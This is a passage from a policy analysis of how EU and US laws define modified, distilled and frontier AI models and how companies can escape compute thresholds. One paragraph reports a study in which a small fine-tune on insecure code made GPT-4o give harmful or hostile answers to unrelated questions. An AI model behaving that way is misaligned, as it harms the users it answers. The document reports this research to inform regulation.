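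When a company does have to calculate a total, the Commission counts the compute used to train any weights the model takes from another model. If the model instead learned from another model's unpublished outputs, the Commission counts the compute used to generate those outputs but not the compute used to train the model that produced them. Suppose a company starts with a parent model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. If it prunes the parent and retrains what remains with 5 × 10^24 operations, the total is 9.5 × 10^25. If it uses the same 5 × 10^24 to distil the parent into a fresh model, the total is half the 10^25 threshold, even though the two small models might be equally capable. The US export entry for weights, now withdrawn, avoided this difference by counting the parent's training compute in many cases of distillation.

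The guidelines are less clear about a provider that distils its own model. The Commission reads the word "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation blur a model's boundaries, so the student model might count as a later stage of its teacher. But leaving out the teacher's compute makes sense only if the student is a separate model.

### American definitions of a modified model

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) counts later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" toward a model's compute total. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this total as cumulative, but that does not settle whether a company that modifies another company's model must also count the compute the other company used.

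SB 53 also requires a transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. These developers therefore write the test that binds them, as IBM did in 1969, but they now have to publish it.

New York's original RAISE Act had a separate rule for distillation. According to a client alert on JD Supra, the Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these for more than $5 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed this version on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows that the amendment replaced the definitions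 with California's wording, which doesn't mention distillation. Developers' duties don't begin until January 2027, so the distillation rule never applied to anyone.

California's vetoed SB 1047 had the most detailed scheme. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced a new covered model. Less fine-tuning than that would have produced a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The original developer's safety duties would have extended to derivatives, so every version of a covered model would have had a legal status and usually a company responsible for it. The scheme would not have applied to modified versions of models that weren't already covered.

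### One model under every test

Suppose a company called Alder trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations. Another company, Birch, obtains the weights and fine-tunes them with 2 × 10^25 operations, about 22% of what Alder used, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. Birch's fine-tuning would cost about $20 million at the price Pistillo and Villalobos use, $100 million for 10^26 operations.

| Text | Status of Birch's model | Who has duties for it |
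|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, if Birch knows or can estimate Alder's compute | not a new model, because 22% is less than a third | Alder, for the base model |
| EU guidelines, if Birch can't | a new model that presumably poses systemic risk | Birch |
| California SB 53 | arguably a frontier model | apparently nobody |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | arguably a frontier model | apparently nobody, unless the companies acted in concert |
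| New York RAISE Act, original text | probably not covered | nobody |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | neither covered nor a derivative | nobody |

In the EU, the result depends on whether Birch can estimate how much compute Alder used to train the original model. Birch's fine-tuning used well under a third of that amount, but six times the fixed threshold for modifiers who can't estimate it. Alder could therefore impose the full systemic-risk duties on Birch by keeping its training compute secret. Birch has a reason to produce an estimate, since any figure of 6 × 10^25 or more would exempt it from those duties. The outside estimates of Claude's training compute were perhaps four times too high, and overestimates like that would exempt modifiers who ought to be covered.

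California's definitions seem to allow a frontier model that no frontier developer made. The count appears to include all the computation used to make a model, whoever did it, so Birch's version, at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, is a frontier model. But only frontier developers have duties, and a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Alder used 9 × 10^25 operations and Birch used 2 × 10^25, both below the threshold. A regulator could argue that Birch inherits Alder's training run under the counting rule, but "has used" is hard to apply to work that another company did and paid for. If Alder had done the same fine-tuning itself, it would clearly have been a frontier developer.

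New York's amended act has the same wording but defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If Alder and Birch had planned the two stages together, New York could treat them as one developer that had used 1.1 × 10^26 operations. California's definitions have no equivalent. They mention affiliates, meaning companies under common control, but only for adding up revenue.

The answers also change if Birch never receives the weights. Many developers fine-tune models on their own machines, using training data that customers send through an API. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who modified a model, so Alder might count as having modified its own. A later set of answers from the Commission also links a modifier's duties to its operational control over the result, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations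 for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. In California, a customer's order could arguably make Alder a frontier developer, since Alder's machines would have done all the computing.

Most of the American results would be different if Alder had built a slightly larger base model, trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Alder would then have been a frontier developer from the start, and Birch's version would have been a derivative under SB 1047. Birch would still have had no duties under SB 53.

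### Estimates of how much a modification saves

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, in one step or in total. They excluded smaller amounts because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute and is too common for regulators to track. Birch's fine-tuning, at 22%, would have counted, and its model would have been above the threshold.

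The 15% figure comes from research on how quickly a model's prediction error falls as pre-training compute grows:

1. Measurements of this error vary by about 1%, so an improvement has to reach about 2% before one can be confident that it is real.
2. The error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15.
3. Reducing it by 2% therefore takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%.
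4. They rounded this up to 15%.

This calculation reflects measurement noise more than danger. If a better test halved the noise, a 1% improvement would be detectable and the limit would fall to about 7%, even though no model had changed. The research also measured ordinary pre-training on broad text, whereas fine-tuning uses examples chosen for a purpose and so can improve a particular skill far more with the same compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions, including a method that greatly improved results on some tasks with only 0.1–1% of the pre-training compute.

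They estimated that distillation and two related methods of reusing models could reduce compute by up to a factor of ten, but the evidence is mixed. Orca, a small model, took about a tenth of the compute of the ChatGPT model it learned from. In a more direct comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Another group used older agents to help train new ones by reinforcement learning. The new agents needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match the old ones, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass them. Several of the other examples measure how much smaller a model became, not how much compute its developer saved. A tenfold saving is therefore closer to a best case than to a typical one.

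They suggested two remedies. A regulator could cover any model whose teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Or it could divide the threshold by ten for models made this way, which would have meant 10^24 operations in the EU. Either remedy needs a definition of a teacher, because chatbot answers are now all over the internet and nearly every new language model learns from some of them. The Commission leaves out publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it from other public data.

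The estimated saving from expansion was 20–76%. The highest figure comes from a model that recognises images. Among the language models in the same experiments, most of which were tiny by current standards, the largest saving was about 60%. To allow for the savings, Pistillo and Villalobos suggested an American threshold of 5 × 10^25 for expanded models, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not explicitly designed to measure savings, and that more research could make them more precise. Their recommendation to build the savings into the thresholds seems premature when the estimates vary this much.

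### Small modifications with large effects

Research since then has weakened the assumption that a modification needs a lot of compute to matter. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 worked solutions, in 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model then solved 15 problems on a 30-question mathematics competition, up from 8. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the fine-tuning used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute Alibaba had used to train the original. Part of the gain came from teaching the model to reason at greater length, so each answer also took more compute. The skill was probably latent in the original model, but that matters little for a law concerned with what people can do with a model.

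A small amount of fine-tuning can also change a model's safety behaviour. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The modified model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time on a selected set and about 6% on a broader one. The original almost never did. The researchers had not tried to produce this behaviour, so a company could cause a similar change by accident.

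Neither modification would come close to a limit of 15%, let alone a third. A compute test can still identify companies large enough to assess a model properly, which is a reasonable way to allocate duties, but it can't show whether the parent model's safety assessment is still valid after a modification.

### Many small changes

A series of modifications can add up to a large one. Suppose four companies each take the previous company's model and add 20% to its total compute. The last model has about 2.1 times the compute of the original (1.2^4), although no company added as much as a third to the model it received. The Commission's test applies to each company's modification separately, so none of the four would become a provider. Under the 15% proposal, a regulator would add up the steps.

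In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) compared the problem to the ship of Theseus. Philosophers disagree about whether that ship is still the same one after sailors have replaced every plank, one at a time. A developer could likewise rewrite all the software that runs a model without changing its answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues think there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a distinct one, and that the choice depends on law and policy.

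Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring how differently the original and modified models behave. A regulator could compare their scores for various abilities. Comparing answers to individual questions is more precise, because two models can each get 80 out of 100 right and still fail on entirely different questions. Where testing would be too expensive, a regulator could use quantities such as fine-tuning compute to predict the change in behavior, once experiments had shown which of them predict it well. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not set a limit on how much a model can change before it counts as a new one.

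Measuring behaviour can still miss gradual change if a company compares each version of its model only with the previous one, because each difference may be small. A regulator would do better to compare each version with the last one that had a full safety assessment. It would then need to decide only whether that assessment still applies, not whether the version is a new model.

### Tracing where a model came from

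An alternative test is lineage, which groups a modified model with its parent however much it has changed. SB 1047 treated derivatives this way. The test is simple to apply if developers honestly report which model they started from, but they may not.

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the two models' weights and concluded that Huawei had expanded the Qwen model instead of training its own from scratch. Reuters reported that Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this, saying it had not built the model by further training another company's model and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

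The correlation was a reason to investigate but not proof. HonestAGI had compared the spread of the weights in each layer, not the weights themselves, and models with similar designs and training methods might have similar patterns even if neither was derived from the other. Huawei's training records would have been much better evidence, but only Huawei had them. The comparison was possible only because both companies had published their weights.

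In another dispute, OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had distilled its models. Comparing weights would not have helped, because distillation does not copy weights. The relevant evidence would be in records of who had sent OpenAI's models large numbers of questions.

When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, the law requires it to consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how complex the decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The table applies two of these criteria to the possible tests for a modified model.

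| Test | Can a developer apply it before training? | Can outsiders verify it? | What it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | yes | sometimes, if both models' weights are public | distillation, and harmless changes to a covered parent |
| Compute | yes | hardly ever | cheap changes with large effects, and merging |
| Capability or behaviour | no | yes, with access to the model | abilities that the tests fail to reveal |
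| Similarity of weights | no | only with both sets of weights | distillation, and small changes to weights that greatly alter behaviour |

Similarity of weights is better used as evidence of lineage than as a separate test. Lineage, behaviour and compute are more useful together. Lineage can determine which models need review, a quick test of behaviour can show whether the old safety assessment still holds, and compute can help decide which company is able to do a new one. This would be more burdensome than a single numerical threshold, since even a small company that modified a covered model would have to run some tests. A regulator could reduce that burden by having the original developer supply the tests.

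### The five conditions for modified models

When a modified model counts as new, the consequences are heavy in the EU, where the modifier can take on every duty for systemic risk, and light or absent in the United States. Companies have a lot of control over whether a model counts as new. They can choose between inheriting weights and learning from outputs, divide the work among several firms, or decide whether to tell a modifier how much compute the original took. For example, a company that wants a small, capable model can distil a larger one instead of pruning it, and the EU's rules then leave the larger model's compute out of the total.

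Avoiding the tests is usually easy. Most useful modifications use far less than a third of the original model's compute, so their makers don't have to give up anything. Two companies can split one project by contract, and in California that may be enough to leave a frontier model without a frontier developer. Companies could also end up in this position without having thought about the law.

Outsiders can compare published weights, but for closed models they depend on what developers disclose. The EU's AI Office can now demand information, and it sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such requests will work best with the company that originally trained the model. A company that makes the fourth modification may have no records of the earlier steps and may not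 know what its model descends from.

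## Ways to write definitions that resist avoidance

Under most of the rules for chips, models and modified models, companies can change the thing being measured faster than officials can change the rule. Drafters have several ways to reduce this advantage, most of them much older than AI, but each has drawbacks. Some make a rule vaguer or broader, others give officials more discretion, and several don't address a company that has simply found a better way to build something.

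### Defining a thing by its function

A functional definition describes a thing by what it does, whatever it is called or made of. California's SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to many different tasks. A developer can't escape this definition by calling its model a search assistant or building it into a chip. Similarly, if a court in 1977 had ordered IBM to sell separately "anything that stores and retrieves records for customers' programs", the order would have applied to a database whether it was above or below the Machine Interface.

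But a functional definition needs interpretation. "Designed for" refers to the developer's intentions, so a company could try to avoid coverage by describing a general model as a tool for lawyers in its planning documents. The definition also covers thousands of small models that raise little concern. California narrows it with the 10^26 threshold, but developers can avoid coverage by staying below that number.

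In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado prefers the functional test in Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act, which compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. The test needs no updating when the frontier moves. But once better models appear, it might exclude an older model that can still help someone attack a power grid. The test therefore suits rules about new and unknown risks better than rules about a danger that officials have already identified.

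### Joining criteria with "or"

If a rule covers anything that meets either of two criteria, a company can avoid it only by meeting neither. The 2022 chip rule joined its criteria with "and", so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links between chips.

New York's original RAISE Act defined covered models as large models "or" models distilled from them, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A developer therefore could not have escaped the definition by training a small model on a covered model's answers. However, the definition joined the size condition for large models to a second condition with "and", requiring that the model also cost more than $100 million in compute. This would have weakened the definition as compute prices fell. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million at first and the price later halved, a large model would have needed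 more than 2 × 10^26 operations to meet the cost condition. The March 2026 amendment removed both the cost condition and the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Adding criteria with "or" also brings in more harmless products. Suppose two tests each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly cover 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated. A rule that joins them with "or" misses only 4% of the dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2) but wrongly covers almost 10% of the harmless ones (1 − 0.95²). With "and", it wrongly covers only 0.25% of the harmless models but misses 36% of the dangerous ones. The errors of real tests tend to overlap, so a second criterion usually helps less than this.

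### Adding related things together

A company may be able to split a cluster, a model or itself into parts that each fall below a limit. An aggregation clause counts those parts together. SB 53, for example, combines the revenue of companies under common control, so a large company can't qualify as a small developer by moving its AI research into a subsidiary that sells nothing.

A test of common control does not cover independent companies that cooperate by contract, as Alder and Birch did in the earlier example. It can also treat similar laboratories differently. If a supermarket chain with $10 billion in revenue owned a laboratory that had trained one frontier model, the laboratory would count as a large frontier developer. A laboratory doing identical work with money from many small investors would not count until its own revenue passed $500 million.

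Drafters also have to decide which compute and which related models to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, consider models that learn continuously after release. Counting all the compute used to run these models would put many ordinary products over the threshold. The paper also describes a hypothetical covered model that discovers a more efficient architecture. If a new model is covered because it uses that architecture, and it helps to discover another, models built on the second discovery might be covered too. A rule that extended coverage through every such link would eventually cover most of the industry.

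### General anti-avoidance clauses

Tax authorities have long experience with clauses aimed at avoidance in general. A well-known American case began in 1928, when Evelyn Gregory wanted some shares that her company owned. If the company had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. She instead set up a second company, had the shares moved into it, and dissolved it six days after founding it. On paper this was a corporate reorganisation, which would have lowered her tax bill. The Supreme Court ruled in 1935 that, although Gregory had followed the wording of the statute, this was not a reorganisation in the sense Congress intended, because the second company had no business purpose.

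Courts developed this idea into the "economic substance" doctrine but disagreed about the test, which Congress defined in 2010 in section 7701(o) of the tax code. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it other than that effect. Britain took a more cautious approach in its 2013 general anti-abuse rule, which applies only if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. A panel of outside experts gives an opinion before the tax authority uses the rule. The panel gave its first opinion in 2017, on a scheme that rewarded employees with gold bullion.

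These clauses work against contrived arrangements, including ones that no drafter foresaw. But their meaning becomes clear only through decided cases, and tax law has produced many of those because it applies to so many taxpayers. An AI law that applies to a dozen companies might go years without a ruling.

The US export regulations have a narrower clause, section 764.2(h), which forbids transactions made with intent to evade the rules. When Nvidia brought out the A800, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its formula instead of accusing the company of evasion. That was probably wise, because publishing a limit encourages companies to design products that meet it. The A800 would have been more vulnerable to a test like the one in the tax code, because its slower links had no obvious purpose except to satisfy the rule. But the chip really was slower, so a judge would have had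 to decide how much lost performance counts as a change of substance. Neither kind of clause would apply to a developer that trains with less compute to save money.

### Powers to amend and designate

A legislature can also let officials change the definition or designate a particular product that falls outside it. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission both powers. A change to the compute threshold takes effect if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Before designating an individual model, the Commission must consider the factors listed in Annex XIII, such as the model's size, its results in tests and the number of its users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

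Amending the threshold helps when it has become outdated, while designation covers a single powerful model just below it. Officials can only designate a model they know about, and a developer has no duty to notify them of a model below the threshold. Designation also makes it harder for developers to predict their duties when they start training a model.

American states have been warier of giving officials this power. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns and replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by 1 January 2027. New York gave a new state office authority to make rules under its act. Federal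 agencies need particularly clear authority from Congress because of recent Supreme Court decisions, which *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and an agency that claims power over a question of major importance must show that Congress clearly granted it.

### Capability tests

All these methods can be combined with a compute threshold, but a legislator could also replace the threshold with a test of what the model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes keeping compute as a first filter and using capability to determine which models need extra safety measures. In theory, a limit on risk itself would be better still, such as the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe landing must have a probability of no more than one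 in a billion per flight-hour. But nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably enough to rely on such a limit alone.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses a capability test. It directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency makes the determination after consulting other officials. More efficient training and distillation don't help a developer avoid this kind of test, because only the model's abilities matter. But the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, so a developer can decline to take part in the framework.

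The secrecy of the test has drawn most of the criticism. IAPS, a research institute, notes that the order doesn't specify which factors will decide coverage or how many of them will be made public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. IBM had the same double role when it decided what was "essential to run the hardware", although the NSA doesn't sell the products it judges. The Federation proposes that independent, government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should check the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. This seems a sensible answer, since a public test of hacking ability would show developers exactly what to train for or hide.

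Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a capability test can also discourage developers from investigating their own models if the law covers only models with known dangerous properties. Regulators currently learn much of what they know from those investigations. The properties may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, so a law that applies only after a clear test result may apply too late.

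### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, would avoid most of these difficulties by regulating the company. Their sample clause would cover anyone who had spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to spend that much in the current one. The law's duties could range from simple disclosure to the close supervision that nuclear power plants receive.

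Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so financial regulators watch the whole institution. An AI developer can also cause harm in ways that no definition of a model covers, for instance by letting a rival government steal a powerful training method.

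Their approach would remove the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. A covered company would report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models. It would also report major decisions between those dates, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new system, so it could not avoid the duty by relabelling.

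The obvious way to avoid a spending test is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking. They also think an attempt to split up a frontier company would be conspicuous because there are so few of them.

They admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies with far smaller budgets, but argue that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, written in 2025 by experts Governor Newsom had convened, was sceptical of thresholds based on general features of a developer. A small company can build a very capable model, and a large company may do nothing dangerous with AI.

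A spending test also has to define which spending counts. The sample clause counts spending on activities "intended to develop or train" advanced models, and describes those models by their broad abilities. A company with $1.2 billion in AI spending might classify $300 million of it as chip design or product support. Accountants, rather than engineers, would then argue over the classification, but they would work from records that an auditor can check and that the company mostly has to keep anyway.

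Current statutes use financial thresholds mainly to narrow a model-based rule, as California's $500 million revenue test does. New York first used a spending test of $100 million in total compute costs, but adopted California's revenue test in 2026. Revenue is easier to check than research spending, but a revenue test can exempt a laboratory that a spending test would cover, such as one that has raised billions of dollars from investors and has nothing on sale.

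Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a compromise in which training one model with more than 10^26 operations would bring all of a developer's risky activities under the law. California could adopt it with a small change to SB 53, which already identifies frontier developers this way but requires their safety frameworks to cover only frontier models. If the frameworks had to cover every model, a company that had trained one model above the threshold could no longer exclude its more efficient models.

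### Fixed lines and open standards

People who defend fixed lines argue that a developer trying to obey the law needs to know whether duties will follow before it spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run. With a numerical threshold, it can find out without a lawyer's opinion. Fixed lines are also easy for regulators to apply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* concedes that compute thresholds are imperfect but considers them among the best options available. Defenders also argue that a number limits what officials can do to a company they dislike. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from a campaign group that wants more AI regulation, complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria".

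Critics reply that a fixed compute threshold soon stops measuring what legislators cared about. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that fixed thresholds suited a period when progress came from ever larger pre-training runs. Regulators could see who was using the most chips and electricity, and could roughly predict what the resulting models would do. They can predict much less when progress comes from other methods. Maldonado adds that an outdated threshold can cover too many models. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 operations, and she cites Epoch AI projections that about 30 notable models will exceed that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

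Much of this disagreement depends on how fast governments update their definitions. The record so far is mixed.

| Change | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department required licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by letter | 3 days after their launch |
| Agencies finalised the framework for "covered frontier models", without publishing it | about 2 months |
| New York replaced its definition of a frontier model | 80 days from the bill's introduction to signature |
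| BIS rewrote its chip definition after the A800 | about a year |
| BIS regulated rented computing after acknowledging the problem | about 3 years |
| US legislators moved the 10^26 threshold, first used in October 2023 | not yet |

New York's 80 days show that a legislature can act quickly once the governor and legislators have agreed on a text. But the amendment copied another state's definition and did not respond to changes in technology. BIS has been faster than legislatures partly because Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual procedures for making rules and challenging them in court.

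The critics' best evidence is that the threshold has not changed. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 5 × 10^23 three years later. Even with a threefold yearly fall, it would take less than 4 × 10^24.

Good evidence also supports the defenders' worry about discretion. The fastest change in the table was the letter about Anthropic's models, which the government sent without publishing its evidence and withdrew 18 days later. A fixed line with a power to designate exceptions seems better than either extreme, provided officials must give reasons and the company can challenge the decision quickly. The EU's AI Act comes close to this, but a designated provider must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider.

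### One device under every method

Suppose a company called Cedar trains a model with 90 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training takes about 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below every threshold in force. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights fill only 45 gigabytes, so Cedar sells the model inside a desktop box that works offline. The model is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in banks' software. Cedar spends $2 billion a year on AI research but has only $300 million in revenue. Meanwhile, an appliance maker with $10 billion in revenue sells an oven that uses a small language model to answer cooking questions.

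A model could realistically be capable with modest training compute. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that its Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that its future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025). Cedar's model is small, but Epoch AI warned that reasoning training could produce models far more capable than their total compute suggests.

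| Method | Does it cover Cedar's box? | Harmless products it may also cover |
|---|---|---|
| Functional definition with no threshold | yes | the oven, and thousands of other small models |
| Threshold "or" distillation from a frontier model | only if Cedar used distillation | distilled models with no dangerous skill |
| Adding up related models or companies | no, unless Cedar had split the training | collections of small, unrelated models |
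| General anti-avoidance clause | only if Cedar was trying to avoid the law | few, but companies near the line need advice |
| Threshold lowered to 5 × 10^24 | yes | many ordinary models |
| Designation | yes, if officials know about it | few |
| Test of cyber abilities | yes, if somebody tests it | programs that find flaws so that owners can fix them |
| Research spending above $1 billion | yes | Cedar's other products |
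| Revenue above $500 million, with no other test | no | the oven |

The box causes few problems for a well-drafted law. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, which includes selling it in a box. The model's low training compute is much harder to deal with, as is the lack of any duty to tell a regulator about the model. Designation and capability tests would be the most precise methods, but both depend on someone noticing the product. Once Cedar has sold a few thousand boxes that never connect to the internet, it can't withdraw the model or see what buyers do with it.

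The spending test avoids this problem because the regulator would already know about Cedar and could require it to test new models before selling them. The test would also cover Cedar's harmless products, but the duties for those could be as light as a line in a regular report. If Cedar spent only $50 million a year, it would escape the test. To find its box in time, a regulator would need another source of information, such as a whistleblower, a security researcher who bought one, or routine testing of products that companies advertise for finding software flaws.
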